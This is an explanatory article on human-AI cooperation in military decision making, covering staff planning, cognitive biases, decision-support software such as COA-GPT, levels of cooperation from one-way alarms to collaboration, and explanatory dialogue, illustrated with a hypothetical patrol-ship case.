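# Human-AI Cooperation in Military Decision Making: Explanatory Dialogue, Trust Calibration and Levels of Teaming

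## Military decisions, their usual errors, and what decision-support software does

Research on human-AI cooperation in military decision making studies how officers and software can share the work of judging a situation and choosing a response. The software, called a decision-support system, gathers, interprets or ranks information, or proposes actions, for a person who decides. According to *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, public argument about military AI began with weapons and turned to decision support only later. One group of researchers, who have presented much of their work through NATO's Science and Technology Organization, wants these systems built so that officer and machine explain their reasoning to each other and learn how far to rely on each other. Judging that proposal requires knowing how staffs decide without it, what mistakes they tend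 to make, and what the software already does for them.

### How a staff reaches a decision

Commanders of large forces plan with a staff of officers, each with a field such as intelligence, operations or supply. The staff prepares the commander's decisions, and military doctrine sets the order in which they work. For the NATO allies, the main text is *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations (AJP-5)* (2026). Its Edition B, which the British government released on 19 June 2026, builds risk management into each stage of planning.

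American versions of the process follow the same sequence but differ in detail. In the U.S. Army War College's *AY23 Campaign Planning Handbook*, planners begin with mission analysis, in which they establish what the higher command wants, what forces they have, what limits they must work within, and whom they face. They then develop courses of action, which are alternative plans for the same mission. For example, one plan might take a town by a direct attack over the bridge, and another by a crossing upstream. Next, staff officers wargame each plan move by move, with someone playing the enemy, to find where it fails. They compare the plans against criteria such as speed or expected losses. The commander approves a plan, amends it, or sends the staff back to work. Once the commander has chosen, the staff turns the plan into an order.

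The U.S. Army Sergeants Major Academy's *Introduction to the Joint Operation Planning Process (JOPP)* adds plan assessment as a final step, because the situation will have changed from what the planners assumed by the time units act on the plan. *Staff Organization and Operations*, an older Department of the Army manual, calls for the staff to send warning orders to subordinate units at three points before the final order so that they can start preparing. A commander who changes the plan late wastes some of that preparation, which gives everyone involved a reason to stay with the first idea.

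Developing courses of action alone takes a staff hours, if not days, according to Gallitelli (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, and the staff usually has the time and people to evaluate only two or three of them. Gallitelli, a major in the Italian Army, sees this as one of the main opportunities for AI.

Decisions lower down the chain of command take much less time. The officer responsible for a naval group's air defence has to decide which frigate engages an incoming threat without first holding a wargame. *Roles of AI and Simulation for Military Decision Making* (2018), by Kerbusch, Keijser and Smit of the Dutch research institute TNO, gives a description that fits both kinds of decision. It starts from the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which the American colonel John Boyd drew from his experience of air combat in the Korean War.

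The TNO researchers add what they call a world model to Boyd's four steps. It contains everything relevant that the decision maker believes to be true, including uncertainties and assumptions. While observing, an analyst turns raw sensor data and reports into identified people, vehicles and events. While orienting, the analyst reasons about them and forms hypotheses, for example about what the opponent intends. Sometimes the analyst finds that something left out as irrelevant does matter, and has to rebuild the model. The decision maker then uses the model to predict the consequences of each option. Acting changes the real world, and the cycle begins again. An action may also be an order to a lower unit, which then runs its own cycle with a different model of what matters.

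A world model can be a shared picture on a screen or exist entirely in one officer's head. The difference matters greatly for software design because a program can check or simulate only what somebody has made explicit. Several of the errors below begin with assumptions that an officer never voiced, which software therefore cannot check.

### Where judgement tends to go wrong

A cognitive bias is a systematic tendency to make judgments that the evidence does not support. *Human Biases and Errors Impacting Military Decision Making* (Kodilkar, 2025), a brief for India's Centre for Land Warfare Studies, describes one such bias, anchoring, as relying too heavily on one data point. For example, if a first report places one enemy battalion in a valley and later reports indicate three, the staff might raise its estimate only to two.

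Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes and to explain away the rest. An intelligence officer who expects an attack from the north may read a column of tanks moving south as a deception. In groupthink, members of a close staff suppress their doubts to keep agreement. If the commander praises one landing beach at the first briefing, an officer who worries about the tides may keep quiet. People also oversimplify when their workload is heavy. A watch officer with forty contacts on the screen may sort them by speed alone and treat everything slow as harmless.

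The planning process includes partial remedies. Wargaming requires someone to argue for the enemy, and requiring a staff to develop several courses of action discourages it from settling on the first. Both take time that a hard-pressed staff lacks.

How strong these tendencies are among soldiers is less certain than the literature suggests. Kodilkar concedes that most of the research concerns civilians and that work on military decisions is limited. Trained officers who rehearse their procedures might do better than the students and office workers in the usual experiments, though fatigue, danger and rank might equally make them do worse. There is good reason to suspect that officers have these biases, but anyone who builds software to correct them should first measure whether they do.

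The best-documented military example of oversimplifying is the body count in Vietnam, an error made by the whole institution. Because captured ground meant little there, the American command under Defense Secretary Robert McNamara measured progress by counting enemy dead. Units inflated the figures to please their superiors, as Gallitelli recounts, and the figures did not measure the enemy's determination to go on fighting. General Douglas Kinnard's later study *The War Managers* found that only 2 percent of American commanders thought the body count an effective measure, yet reports had continued to rely on it. Software that ranks plans by numbers can repeat this error much faster.

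### What the software offers

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) sorts the hoped-for outputs of machine learning in military decision making into descriptions of the present, predictions, and proposals for action. All three depend on fused sensor data, and developers hope they will help commanders obey the law as well as gain an advantage. Kerbusch and colleagues sort by task instead, into four roles. In sensing, pattern recognition finds people in images or anomalies in a stream of data. In situation understanding, a program combines scattered reports with general knowledge, such as the enemy's doctrine, to form hypotheses about intent. Plan generation uses search and optimisation to produce courses of action. Learning updates the system's knowledge when an assumption fails, so that every later step uses the correction.

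One example is a campaign to cut off an adversary's income from oil. Analysts first map the oil industry, including wells, refineries, pipelines, roads and perhaps key people. Algorithms search imagery and intercepted signals for these elements and build a model of how they depend on one another. A second program calculates the effects of losing each element and how long those effects would last, then ranks the elements against the mission's aims. If the model has too little information to support a ranking, the program issues a request for more intelligence. A human analyst checks the result and can redirect parts of the calculation. Other programs match the available forces to the chosen targets, simulate the resulting plans, and later help assess whether the action had the intended effect.

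Kerbusch and colleagues see a benefit in such a ranking apart from speed. Decision makers must state what they value and how much, so others can trace the result back to those statements. This partly counters groupthink and unstated assumptions. The ranking also carries the same danger as relying on body counts, because it leaves out anything that nobody can express as a value.

They also describe a "virtual analyst", a program that works beside the human analyst and keeps challenging assumptions, hypotheses and biases. Warning of possible bias is the most ambitious function on the list. The program would need a model of the particular user to recognise a slant in that person's reasoning, and would have to explain its objection in terms the user can evaluate. They explore ideas for one planning process and report no trial of a working system. Data summaries and pattern detection are much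 better established.

How much any of these functions can help a commander depends on the question the software has to answer. *AI for Military Decision Making* (April 2025), by Probasco, Toner and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), separates predictions based on physical laws, such as the flight of a shell, from predictions about people, such as what the enemy will do. Accurate models for predicting people do not exist, and nobody can observe the decisive data directly. More computing power does not remove that uncertainty. The data are also flawed because wars are rare and provide few examples, sensors cover only some places, and the enemy tries to deceive them. Systems also tend to fail when conditions differ from those in their training data, which is likely to happen often in war.

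Kodilkar points out that programmers' biases and biases in the data can pass into the output of decision-support software. The user may then add automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

### What language models have added

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. Earlier planning software needed input in a special form. In the oil example, somebody has to translate the analysis into entities and functional relations before the software can start ranking. A language model accepts the commander's intent in ordinary sentences, along with maps and images, and accepts corrections the same way.

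Gallitelli looks most closely at COA-GPT, an experimental program from the U.S. Army's research laboratory ("COA" stands for "course of action"). Staff officers give it the mission, the situation and military doctrine. The model proposes a course of action, the officers comment, and the model revises it. Once the officers approve a plan, the program simulates it and scores the outcome. It can produce a plan in seconds and can generate dozens of alternatives from the same starting position.

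COA-GPT reports three measures: friendly losses, enemy losses, and a "total reward" that adds 10 for eliminating enemy forces or seizing key terrain and subtracts 10 when friendly units are lost or retreat. Suppose plan A destroys five enemy units and loses three friendly ones. Its reward is 5 × 10 − 3 × 10 = 20. Plan B bypasses the enemy, takes a single bridge that makes the whole enemy position untenable, and loses no units. Its reward is 10. Plan A scores higher, though most commanders would choose B. The separate count of friendly losses would at least show them that A loses more units, but none of the three measures reflects that taking the bridge decides the battle.

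Gallitelli makes this kind of objection and ties it directly to the body count. The measures favour attrition over manoeuvre and leave out civilians, the will of either side and long-term consequences. The simulation also assumes that the position of every unit is known exactly and that nothing goes wrong by accident. He thinks numbers are useful for working out whether a force is large enough for its task, but are poor forecasts of who will win.

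A staff that can examine three plans carefully cannot examine forty as carefully, so it has to rely on a ranking to select which ones to examine. If the plans are ranked by total reward, plan B may never reach the commander, who will still formally make the choice, but only among the plans that scored highest.

A July 2025 survey from NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence, *AI in Military C2-Systems* by van Rijn, Saylam and colleagues, is less guarded. It credits recent advances with transforming decision processes and improving situational awareness. CSET warned of false expectations the same year, noting that language models can produce confident-sounding errors, invent justifications, and make users more likely to accept a bad recommendation. Gallitelli cites a test in which ChatGPT 3.5 gave two correct references out of ten and Bard gave four. Both systems are long out of date,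 so these results should not be applied to current ones. Invented justifications are a more lasting worry for anyone who wants officers to question their software, because a fluent explanation may not give the actual reason for a recommendation.

### The proposal of 2018

Karel van den Bosch and Adelbert Bronkhorst, also of TNO, proposed human-AI cooperation before language models of this kind existed. In "Human-AI Cooperation to Benefit Military Decision Making" (2018), they observe that people and machines have different strengths and weaknesses, and call for systems in which the two reach a judgement together. Person and system would explain themselves and adapt to each other, and their cooperation could rise through levels, from one-way messages to teaming. On this view, an officer should be able to tell the system something that the sensors do not show, and the system should be able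 to use it.

They presented the paper in Bordeaux at IST-160, a specialists' meeting of NATO's Science and Technology Organization, where Kerbusch and colleagues also presented theirs. According to Poland's report for the U.S. Air Force, *NATO focuses on big data and artificial intelligence*, the meeting ran from 30 May to 1 June 2018 and drew about 300 experts from some 20 NATO countries. The organisers wanted to inform decisions on technology, funding and operations. Much of the discussion was about how to collect and combine data. The human-machine interface was one of several topics, and the participants named combining autonomous and human decision support as a major challenge.

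A paper in such proceedings expresses its authors' views, not Alliance policy. It binds nobody, unlike a planning doctrine such as AJP-5, which the Alliance issues for its forces to follow. But the ideas did spread within NATO. An August 2022 report from NATO's Chief Scientist summarised its research as recommending explainable AI and human-machine teams that improve by learning together. That report also states that it does not represent the official position of NATO or any government.

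### The patrol-ship case

In a hypothetical case, a warship is patrolling waters where fishing boats work when several small boats approach it. The ship's decision-support system rates them as probably hostile, and the officer in charge has a few minutes to judge whether they are.

TNO has used a similar scenario. In van Diggelen's (2019) slides, *Applying team design patterns to achieve meaningful human control*, small craft move towards a ship, some probably fishing boats and others probably fast attack craft. The slides list information overload and lack of time among the difficulties.

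In the invented case, the officer could mistakenly kill fishermen or lose the ship by failing to recognise an attack. Because "probably hostile" is the first judgement offered, the officer may anchor on it. The system can predict the boats' arrival time by applying physics to their course and speed. Predicting whether the people aboard mean to attack is a different kind of problem, and the officer may know something relevant that the system does not, such as where the local fleet goes at that hour.

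## Levels of cooperation, from one-way messages to teaming

The officer on the patrol ship knows where the local fishing fleet goes at that hour, but the system that rated the boats lacks this information. Whether the officer's knowledge can change the rating depends on how the designers let officer and system communicate. Van den Bosch and Bronkhorst ranked the possibilities on a scale that, according to Li (2024) in *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems*, has three levels: unidirectional interaction, bidirectional interaction and collaboration. Li applied the scale in a survey of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and found that most methods reached only the lowest level. The survey covers work from 2011 to 2022 in one branch of AI, so it is a poor guide to what present-day chat programs can do.

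The names of the levels show which way messages flow and whether the two parties share the work, but not what each party has to know about the other or how each arrangement might fail. The patrol-ship case helps fill in these details, though another designer might draw the boundaries between levels slightly differently.

### One-way messages

At the unidirectional level, the system sends its result to the officer and receives nothing back. A red symbol appears over the boats with the words "probably hostile", and the officer can act on it or ignore it. The system needs no information about the officer, but the officer needs to know a lot about the system, such as what its sensors measure, how often it has been wrong about small craft, and whether anyone has tried it in fishing waters.

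Without a way to reply, the officer has to combine "probably hostile" with "the fleet is usually here" in a few minutes, without knowing what the rating is based on, which could be the boats' speed or their failure to answer the radio. Plenty of fishermen ignore the radio but very few travel at forty knots, so a rating based on speed should carry much more weight. Over time, the crew will also learn to disregard the symbol if it turns red every morning when the fleet comes out.

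One-way communication can also go from person to machine. Li counts early machines as unidirectional because people operated them by physical contact and got no feedback. A watch officer who sets a radar filter and is not shown what it removed is in much the same position.

### Two-way exchange

At the bidirectional level, the system sends its rating and the reasons for it, and the officer can ask about the reasons, add a fact or correct one. The system then recalculates the rating. COA-GPT already works roughly like this when it revises a plan in response to staff comments.

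In teaming, the human and the software agent each need some insight into the other. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) calls this bidirectional transparency and treats it as a requirement once agents become teammates rather than tools.

Suppose the system puts the chance that the boats are hostile at 70 percent, or odds of 7 to 3. The officer tells the system that the fishing fleet comes out at this hour. If small boats are therefore four times as likely to be here now when fishing as when attacking, the system divides the odds by four and gets 7 to 12, a chance of about 37 percent. That might be enough for the officer to hail the boats again and hold fire a little longer. But if the system's data already included the fleet's habits and they helped produce the 70 percent, the update counts the same evidence twice, and the chance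 should still be 70 percent.

The officer has to know what evidence the system has already used, and the system has to record the source of each entry the officer makes. The officer also has to know which entries can affect the rating. If the program only logs the officer's remarks and leaves the rating unchanged, the system is still one-way.

At this level, an officer's mistaken correction can make a good rating worse, which cannot happen when the system accepts no corrections. For example, the officer may not know that today is a local holiday on which nobody fishes, or may overlook that an enemy who has watched the harbour for a month would choose the hour when the fleet comes out.

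### Collaboration

At the highest level, the officer and the system pursue a goal together and divide the work. The system tracks all the boats while the officer hails them by radio, and it interrupts the officer if one leaves the group. It also points out, unprompted, that nobody has asked the helicopter crew to take a look. The officer can hand over tasks, take them back, or change the goal, such as from protecting the warship to protecting a nearby tanker.

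Lamballais Tessensohn, van der Vecht and Eikelboom, also at TNO, described such a partner in *How to Cooperate with Intelligent Machines* (2018), published the same year as the NATO paper. They called it a "non-human intelligent collaborator". It understands its goal and shares it with its human colleagues, changes its tasks when the surroundings change, and can explain why it acts as it does. It may advise people or even lead them. They knew of no machine that qualified. A police dog does not qualify either, because it does not understand what its handler is trying to achieve and cannot explain itself.

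The officer and the program now each need an up-to-date picture of what the other is doing and how busy it is, which takes time to develop. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) describes a level of "meta-cooperation", at which the partners work out a common code and form models of themselves and each other, and notes that this relies on longer experience of working together. An officer who has just joined a ship may therefore get little more than alarms from the bridge software, even if it is highly collaborative.

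When a program and an officer share work, a task can be missed because each thinks the other is doing it. For example, if the program hands the southernmost boat back to the officer, who is on the radio and misses the message, neither will track that boat. A plain alarm cannot fail in this way because nobody relies on it to hand a task back. Attachment is another risk. Lamballais Tessensohn and colleagues mention bomb-disposal teams so attached to their robot that they hesitated to send it into danger. An officer might become similarly reluctant to overrule a program after months of good work together, though this is a guess that extends a finding about robots to software.

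Armed forces often use the word "team" for arrangements well below this level. In *What, Why and When?*, a study by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy for the Swiss defence department, Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024) give the example of the British Ministry of Defence, which described human-machine teaming as the effective integration of people, AI and robotics into warfighting systems. They point out that this covers a drone operator whose software recognises targets in the video, whom they regard as a person using an advanced tool. If the description fits every use of AI, the word "teaming" adds nothing. It may also do harm, because an officer promised a teammate could reasonably expect it to notice things an alarm would not.

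Rickli and colleagues propose their own continuum, from tool through collaboration to team. Collaboration is the middle level here but the top level in the 2018 scale. They place Project Maven, in its 2017 form as a Pentagon image-recognition programme for finding objects in surveillance footage, between tool and collaboration. It flagged objects for analysts but did not take over tasks from them or hand any back. They place the "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that flies alongside a piloted one, further along the continuum but still short of a team.

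### Two scales that measure something else

People often confuse two older scales with levels of cooperation. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank (1978), who studied remotely controlled undersea vehicles, ranked how much a computer decides on a ten-step scale. On the first step, the person does everything. On the next three, the computer lists options, narrows them down, or recommends one. On the fifth, it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and on the sixth, it does so unless the person objects in time. On higher steps, it acts first and informs the person afterwards, or only on request. On the tenth, it decides everything and ignores the person.

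A single number was too coarse to describe a whole system. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens (2000) divided a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and allowed a different level of automation for each. The patrol ship's system might gather and analyse data entirely by itself and leave the crew to choose an action and carry it out.

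The other scale grades systems by where a person can intervene. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person before it acts. With a human on the loop, it acts while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene while it runs. *AI Enabling Technologies* (2019), a survey that discusses American defence and intelligence applications, adopts these terms and assigns very consequential decisions, those that may affect lives, to people.

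Much military writing covers human control but not the quality of the exchange between human and machine. *Human in the loop Considerations for Artificial Intelligence C2* (2020), from NATO's centre for command and control (C2COE), cites multinational work that lists the level of human control as an important design consideration. *Losing the Loop*, from INSS, the research institute of the U.S. National Defense University, grades human involvement as assistive, supervisory or higher autonomy. It argues that a supervisor who merely watches a screen is not involved enough, and calls for set points at which the supervisor must review and intervene.

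An officer can be fully in the loop and still be able to tell the system only yes or no. The following programs, which could all be installed on the patrol ship, show how much a single program's position can differ across the three scales.

| What the program does | Exchange with the officer | How much the program decides | Where the officer can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds an alarm when a boat comes within two miles | One-way | Very little | In the loop for every response |
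| Deletes contacts it rates harmless from the screen and does not report it | One-way | Everything about which contacts the officer sees | Out of the loop for the filtering |
| Discusses the boats' intentions with the officer and takes corrections, but controls no equipment | Two-way | Little | In the loop for every response |
| Shares the watch with the officer and re-aims the cameras unless overruled | Collaboration | A good deal about the cameras | On the loop for the cameras |

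The program that deletes contacts has a high level of automation and the lowest possible level of cooperation, while the one that discusses the boats is the reverse. A navy that wanted "more AI" on the bridge could buy either, because the phrase doesn't distinguish automation from cooperation.

The deleting program also shows a weakness in the loop terms. The officer still gives the order to fire and so is formally in the loop, but if the filter mistakes an attack craft for a trawler and removes it from the screen, the officer never gets to decide whether to fire on it. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) similarly argues that by the time someone has to approve a particular strike, algorithms may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, leaving little choice. Requiring approval at every intermediate step would restore that choice but lose the speed, so the article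 proposes embedding human preferences in the software beforehand.

Setting preferences beforehand would help with anything a commander can foresee. For example, a navy can specify that the system must never hide a contact closer than five miles. An officer's knowledge of that morning's fishing is harder to include because nobody thought to write it down. Preferences set beforehand are a one-way message from person to machine, and as with any one-way message, the sender cannot respond to how the receiver interprets it. The software would still need a way to receive corrections during the event.

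Rickli and colleagues argue that moving towards a team "most certainly" requires moving towards autonomy. If so, the two scales are not wholly separate, because a system cannot be at the top of the cooperation scale while at the bottom of the automation scale.

A collaborative program needs some freedom over its own attention and reasoning. When it interrupts the officer unasked, it has selected by itself what deserves attention, and it would be a poor partner if it needed permission each time. But selecting what to bring up is very different from being able to act on the ship. Lamballais Tessensohn and colleagues make a compatible point when they note that partners can depend on each other's skills without the machine having to operate independently. How much freedom the program gets over the ship's cameras, course or weapons is a separate decision, and it could well be given none.

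### Do the levels form a single order?

The levels are ordered in one respect, since each includes the abilities of the one below. A system that can collaborate can also hold a two-way exchange, and a system that can hold a two-way exchange can also send a plain warning.

Actual systems are harder to rank. Suppose the patrol ship can be fitted with one of two. System A answers any question about its rating and takes corrections in ordinary sentences, but it loses those corrections when the watch changes. System B accepts only one kind of correction, made by pressing a button marked "fishing boat", and uses each press to improve its ratings for the rest of the patrol. Both offer "bidirectional interaction", but A allows a richer exchange while B adapts more. An officer on a single four-hour watch might therefore prefer A, and a captain with six weeks at sea might prefer B.

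*Deconstructing Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) deals with this by replacing the single scale with three groups of dimensions, which it calls agency, interaction and adaptation. Each system gets a profile across them, so A and B can differ without one having to rank higher.

Other scales do keep a single line but put partnership in a different place on it. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) sorts a large set of conversations with the Human Agency Scale of Shao and colleagues, which runs from tasks that the AI handles alone to tasks where it cannot function without continuous human involvement. Equal partnership is the midpoint. *From Prompts to Context* (2026) moves from tool to partner to autonomous agent, so a user who goes beyond partner delegates more and quite possibly talks less with the AI. A system at "the highest level" could therefore be one that cooperates closely with people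 or hardly at all, depending on the scale.

The Human Agency Scale also builds success into its definition of equal partnership, which it describes as person and AI "outperforming either alone". It therefore has no place for an officer and a program that work closely together but reach worse judgements than the officer would have reached alone, which is exactly the outcome a navy would want to find out about. A useful scale of cooperation should describe the exchange between person and AI, and experiments should test whether that exchange helps.

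An older classification sorts cooperation by its purpose rather than by the direction of messages. Li and *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* both trace it to Schmidt, in 1991. Augmentative cooperation increases a person's capacity, as when the program follows more boats than anyone could follow by eye. Integrative cooperation combines different kinds of know-how. In debative cooperation, the partners test their judgements against each other's. The officer may well want all three in a single morning, including help tracking the boats and a debate about their intentions. The best form of exchange depends on the function, so it makes little sense to assign the ship's whole system to one level. The three levels of 2018 are better used to describe one function at one time.

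### Is a higher level better?

Official writing tends to assume that closer cooperation between people and machines is desirable. A British government paper, *How do human machine teamed decision makers make decisions* (2024), calls the growing use of human-machine teaming in decisions "inevitable, necessary, and desirable", though it also acknowledges potential risks. One of its reasons is that data now arrive faster than people can take them in. This is a good reason to let machines sort the data but a weaker one for closer cooperation, because questions, corrections and interruptions also take up the officer's limited attention.

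A one-way alarm is the right design for some tasks. If a ship is moving at five metres a second towards a shoal 300 metres ahead and needs 200 metres to turn away, the officer has 100 metres, or twenty seconds, in which to order the turn. An alarm that sounds when the water gets too shallow leaves enough time to give the order, but after a thirty-second conversation about the reliability of the chart, the ship would be too close to the shoal to avoid it.

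The alarm is suitable partly because there is little time, but also because the measurement is simple and usually right, and the response is always the same. A false alarm wastes a few minutes, while a missed one may lead to the loss of the ship. Most importantly, the officer rarely has information that would correct the measurement. An echo sounder can mistake a dense mass of fish for the seabed, and an experienced officer may recognise the pattern, but that correction can wait until the ship has turned.

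The case of the approaching boats is different in nearly every respect. The judgement is about people's intentions, either mistake would be terrible, and the officer may know the decisive fact. There are also minutes rather than seconds to decide, which is enough for a short exchange if the interface is good. These conditions make a strong case for at least a two-way system.

The most direct test would be to give crews the same task at each of the three levels and compare the results, but the studies at hand address the question only indirectly. In *A study into Human AI Co-Learning*, commissioned by the Dutch Ministry of Defence, Schoonderwoerd, van Zoelen and van den Bosch (2022) had people work with a robot partner and gave some of them learning activities about it. Those participants found out what was wrong or missing in the robot's knowledge and how to change its behaviour by adding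 to that knowledge. They also described its behaviour more accurately, but the teams did no better at the task.

This result is awkward for the 2018 proposal, especially since one of the proposal's two originators helped produce it. It does not refute the proposal, because the researchers limit the finding to the task they used, and people would gain little from discovering the robot's gaps if those gaps mattered little to the task. Still, cooperation is supposed to improve decisions through mutual understanding, and in this study understanding improved but performance did not. Anyone who defends higher levels of cooperation because partners come to know each other better needs a further argument that this knowledge leads to better decisions.

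*A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, particularly in decision tasks. The comparison does not sort the experiments by level of cooperation, so it shows little about whether two-way exchange would have improved or worsened the results.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reviews a well-documented drawback of more automation, which researchers call the lumberjack effect. A higher degree of automation gives better results when the system works but makes people more dependent on it, so a failure may do more damage. Whether closer cooperation has a similar effect is an open question. An officer who has discussed contacts with the program all morning may understand the situation better than one who has only watched a screen. But the officer may also have come to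 rely on the program to flag anything doubtful, and be worse off when it misses something.

Lamballais Tessensohn and colleagues draw on lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge, an American competition held between 2012 and 2015. They report that remote control sometimes offered a better chance of success than autonomous behaviour, and that a machine that does 80 percent of a job with active operators can be preferable to one that does the whole job with hardly any involvement from them. The advice was to work out where people and machines complement each other and design from there, which seems more practical than asking how high a level of cooperation to aim for.

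Defenders of the higher levels can reasonably answer the shoal example by pointing out that the level can change with the situation. A system able to collaborate can still give a bare alarm when there are only seconds to act. On the patrol ship, the officer and the program might go over the normal fishing traffic at dawn, exchange a few questions when the boats first appear, and switch to short warnings once the boats are close. Afterwards they could review the event and correct the ratings. Search-and-rescue robots already have something comparable, which Lamballais Tessensohn and colleagues call adjustable autonomy: the operator stays in charge, and the robot gets more independence for particular jobs such as climbing stairs. These robots vary the degree of automation, but a system could vary the degree of exchange in the same way.

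Either the officer or the program has to make the switch, however. Making it by hand gives the officer an extra task at a critical moment, but if the program does it, the officer may keep entering corrections that it no longer uses. Under stress, the search-and-rescue operators go back to remote control whenever they cannot follow what the robot is doing. An officer unsure of the system's current mode might well abandon it too and rely on eyesight and binoculars.

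The best argument for varying the level of cooperation may be that dialogue in quiet hours makes later alarms more useful. Suppose the officer and the program have spent the morning discussing the fishing fleet's habits, and the officer has seen that the program takes them into account. If the program then labels a group of boats "probably hostile" when there is no time for questions, the officer at least knows that the rating already allows for the fishermen. With a system that had never accepted a correction, the officer couldn't be sure of that.

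## Explanation as a dialogue

An explanatory dialogue is an exchange in which a person and a system can question, answer and correct each other's reasoning, as the officer and the program do when they go over the fishing fleet's habits at dawn. A ship's bridge already has simpler forms of communication that resemble it. A status display shows that the system is tracking five contacts, that one camera is down and that its confidence is 70 percent, but not the reasons for that figure. A one-shot explanation adds reasons, such as "fast approach, no reply by radio", but every officer gets the same ones and cannot ask for more.

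Explainable AI research tries to make a model's outputs understandable to people. *Analysing Explanation-Related Interactions in Collaborative Perception-Cognition-Communication-Action* (Roig Vilamala, Furby et al., 2024) observes that the field has mostly produced static explanations, which take no account of what the user wants to know. *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger et al., 2025) quotes someone who works on medical decision software, who sums up such explanations as "this is how I do it, take it or leave it" and says that doctors would rather discuss the recommendation itself.

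### The moves, tried out on the patrol ship

Suppose the system rates five approaching boats as 70 percent likely to be hostile. It started from odds of 1 to 3, which already allow for the usual fishing traffic. It multiplied them by 3.5 because the boats are fast and doubled them because nobody answered the radio, which gives 7 to 3.

The officer asks why the system classifies them as attackers rather than fishermen. This contrast narrows the answer to what distinguishes the two groups. Both use small boats and come out at dawn, so the system leaves those facts out and lists only speed and silence. The officer then asks what would change the answer. The system recalculates without the silence and gets odds of 7 to 6, or about 54 percent. The officer now knows that the silence is worth investigating in the minutes that remain.

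The officer tells the system that skiffs from this harbour carry no radios, a fact it lacked. Their silence is therefore not evidence either way, and the system removes the doubling. The officer also asks what evidence the system has that all five boats are fast. It had measured only the leader's speed and assumed that the others matched it. A new radar reading shows the other four travelling at 12 knots. The system in turn points out a discrepancy that the officer had missed. The fleet normally heads west from the harbour, but these boats are coming from the north.

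The officer and the system both revise their conclusions. The system raises its rating for the leader to 54 percent and returns the other four to the starting figure of 25 percent. The officer, who had been inclined to let the whole group through, points the cameras at the leader and hails it by loudspeaker. Neither could have reached these conclusions alone, because the officer knew about the radios and the system had information about the fleet's usual course.

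The example assumes that the software keeps its evidence in separate factors. Few real systems do, and a neural network has no such factors to show unless its designers add a way to extract them. The software must also apply the officer's remark about radios to the one factor it concerns. A program that subtracted ten points from the total whenever an officer objected would produce a similar conversation, but the new figure would mean very little.

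### What teammates ask each other

Watching human teams is one way to find out which of these moves people use. Roig Vilamala and colleagues ran 20 sessions of a simulation in which two to four people had 20 minutes to find dangerous objects and carry them to a goal area. Each player had a sensor that could be wrong about the danger. Players knew how often their own sensors were wrong, so comparing readings was useful. They sent 2,607 text messages, and four researchers labelled 1,000 of them.

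The most frequent type of message was a ready-made report of a sensor reading, which players could send by pressing a button. Confirmations came next, followed by messages about what somebody was doing and about the features of an object. No message got a "why" label from at least three of the four researchers. The players did discuss why an object might be dangerous, but by exchanging readings and reacting to them.

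An officer on watch will probably do the same, muttering "that's quick for a skiff" far more often than asking "why this and not that?" A program that responds only to explicit questions would miss most requests for an explanation.

Teams that sent more messages tended to collect fewer objects, but a larger share of those was actually dangerous. Roig Vilamala and colleagues take this as a sign that communication helps. But the correlations are weak (−0.28 and 0.30), and with 20 sessions, chance could easily produce either.

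### Knowledge fusion

*Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece and Cerutti, 2019) describes human-agent knowledge fusion, a design for coalition intelligence work. The design combines explainability with "tellability", which means that a person can give the system knowledge and the system updates its model or stored knowledge accordingly. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory and the British Ministry of Defence funded the research.

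In one example, security cameras watch a public marketplace, and an activity-recognition program flags sudden violence in the video. The system fetches recent recordings from microphones in the area and finds rhythmic chanting. It sends the video and audio to an experienced analyst, who recognises a harmless dance ritual from the region. The analyst can tell the system about the dance so that it can take this into account next time. A neural network alone would need many labelled videos to learn this, so the designers pair it with software that stores and reasons with explicit statements, and that might need only one.

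The system's explanation has three layers. Traceability links the explanation to the model's internal states, in this case to the movements in the video that set off the alarm. Justification gives the meaning the system inferred from those movements. Assurance shows that the system considered harmless as well as aggressive activity. Recipients can open the layers they need. An officer in a hurry might look only at the assurance layer, while an auditor would want the traceability layer.

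A system that accepts what people tell it is also easier to fool. Once it has learned to treat violent movement as harmless when people are chanting, attackers have a good reason to chant as a disguise. Preece and Cerutti recognise this risk and want the system to carry uncertainty through all its reasoning, so that chanting would lower the estimated danger but not eliminate it. They present a concept with worked examples but report no trial.

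### Reflection machines

Knowledge fusion relies on people to bring up what they know, but an officer who has anchored on "probably hostile" may never think of the radios. Fischer and colleagues belong to a group that had earlier introduced the reflection machine, a program that questions the user's reasoning. The group wants it to supplement ordinary decision-support software, which does some of that reasoning for the user.

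The decision-support system first makes a recommendation, and the person decides. The reflection machine then compares the decision with the facts of the case and asks about one that fits poorly. For example, a family doctor accepts the software's suggestion that a child's stomach ache comes from winter flu, although the child has no fever. The machine asks whether the doctor considered the lack of fever. It doesn't propose a diagnosis, and the doctor can keep or change the decision.

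The group's prototype covered two medical and two legal cases, each with four possible answers. Its questions ranged from "Are you sure?" to questions about a symptom that contradicted the diagnosis. It asked one question after every decision, and no more than one to avoid overloading the user. Its designers expected people to stop paying attention to frequent, similar questions, and suggested that a later version might step in only when someone had accepted a recommendation without much thought. On the patrol ship, such a version would question an officer who agreed with the rating after three seconds, but not one who had spent a minute on it.

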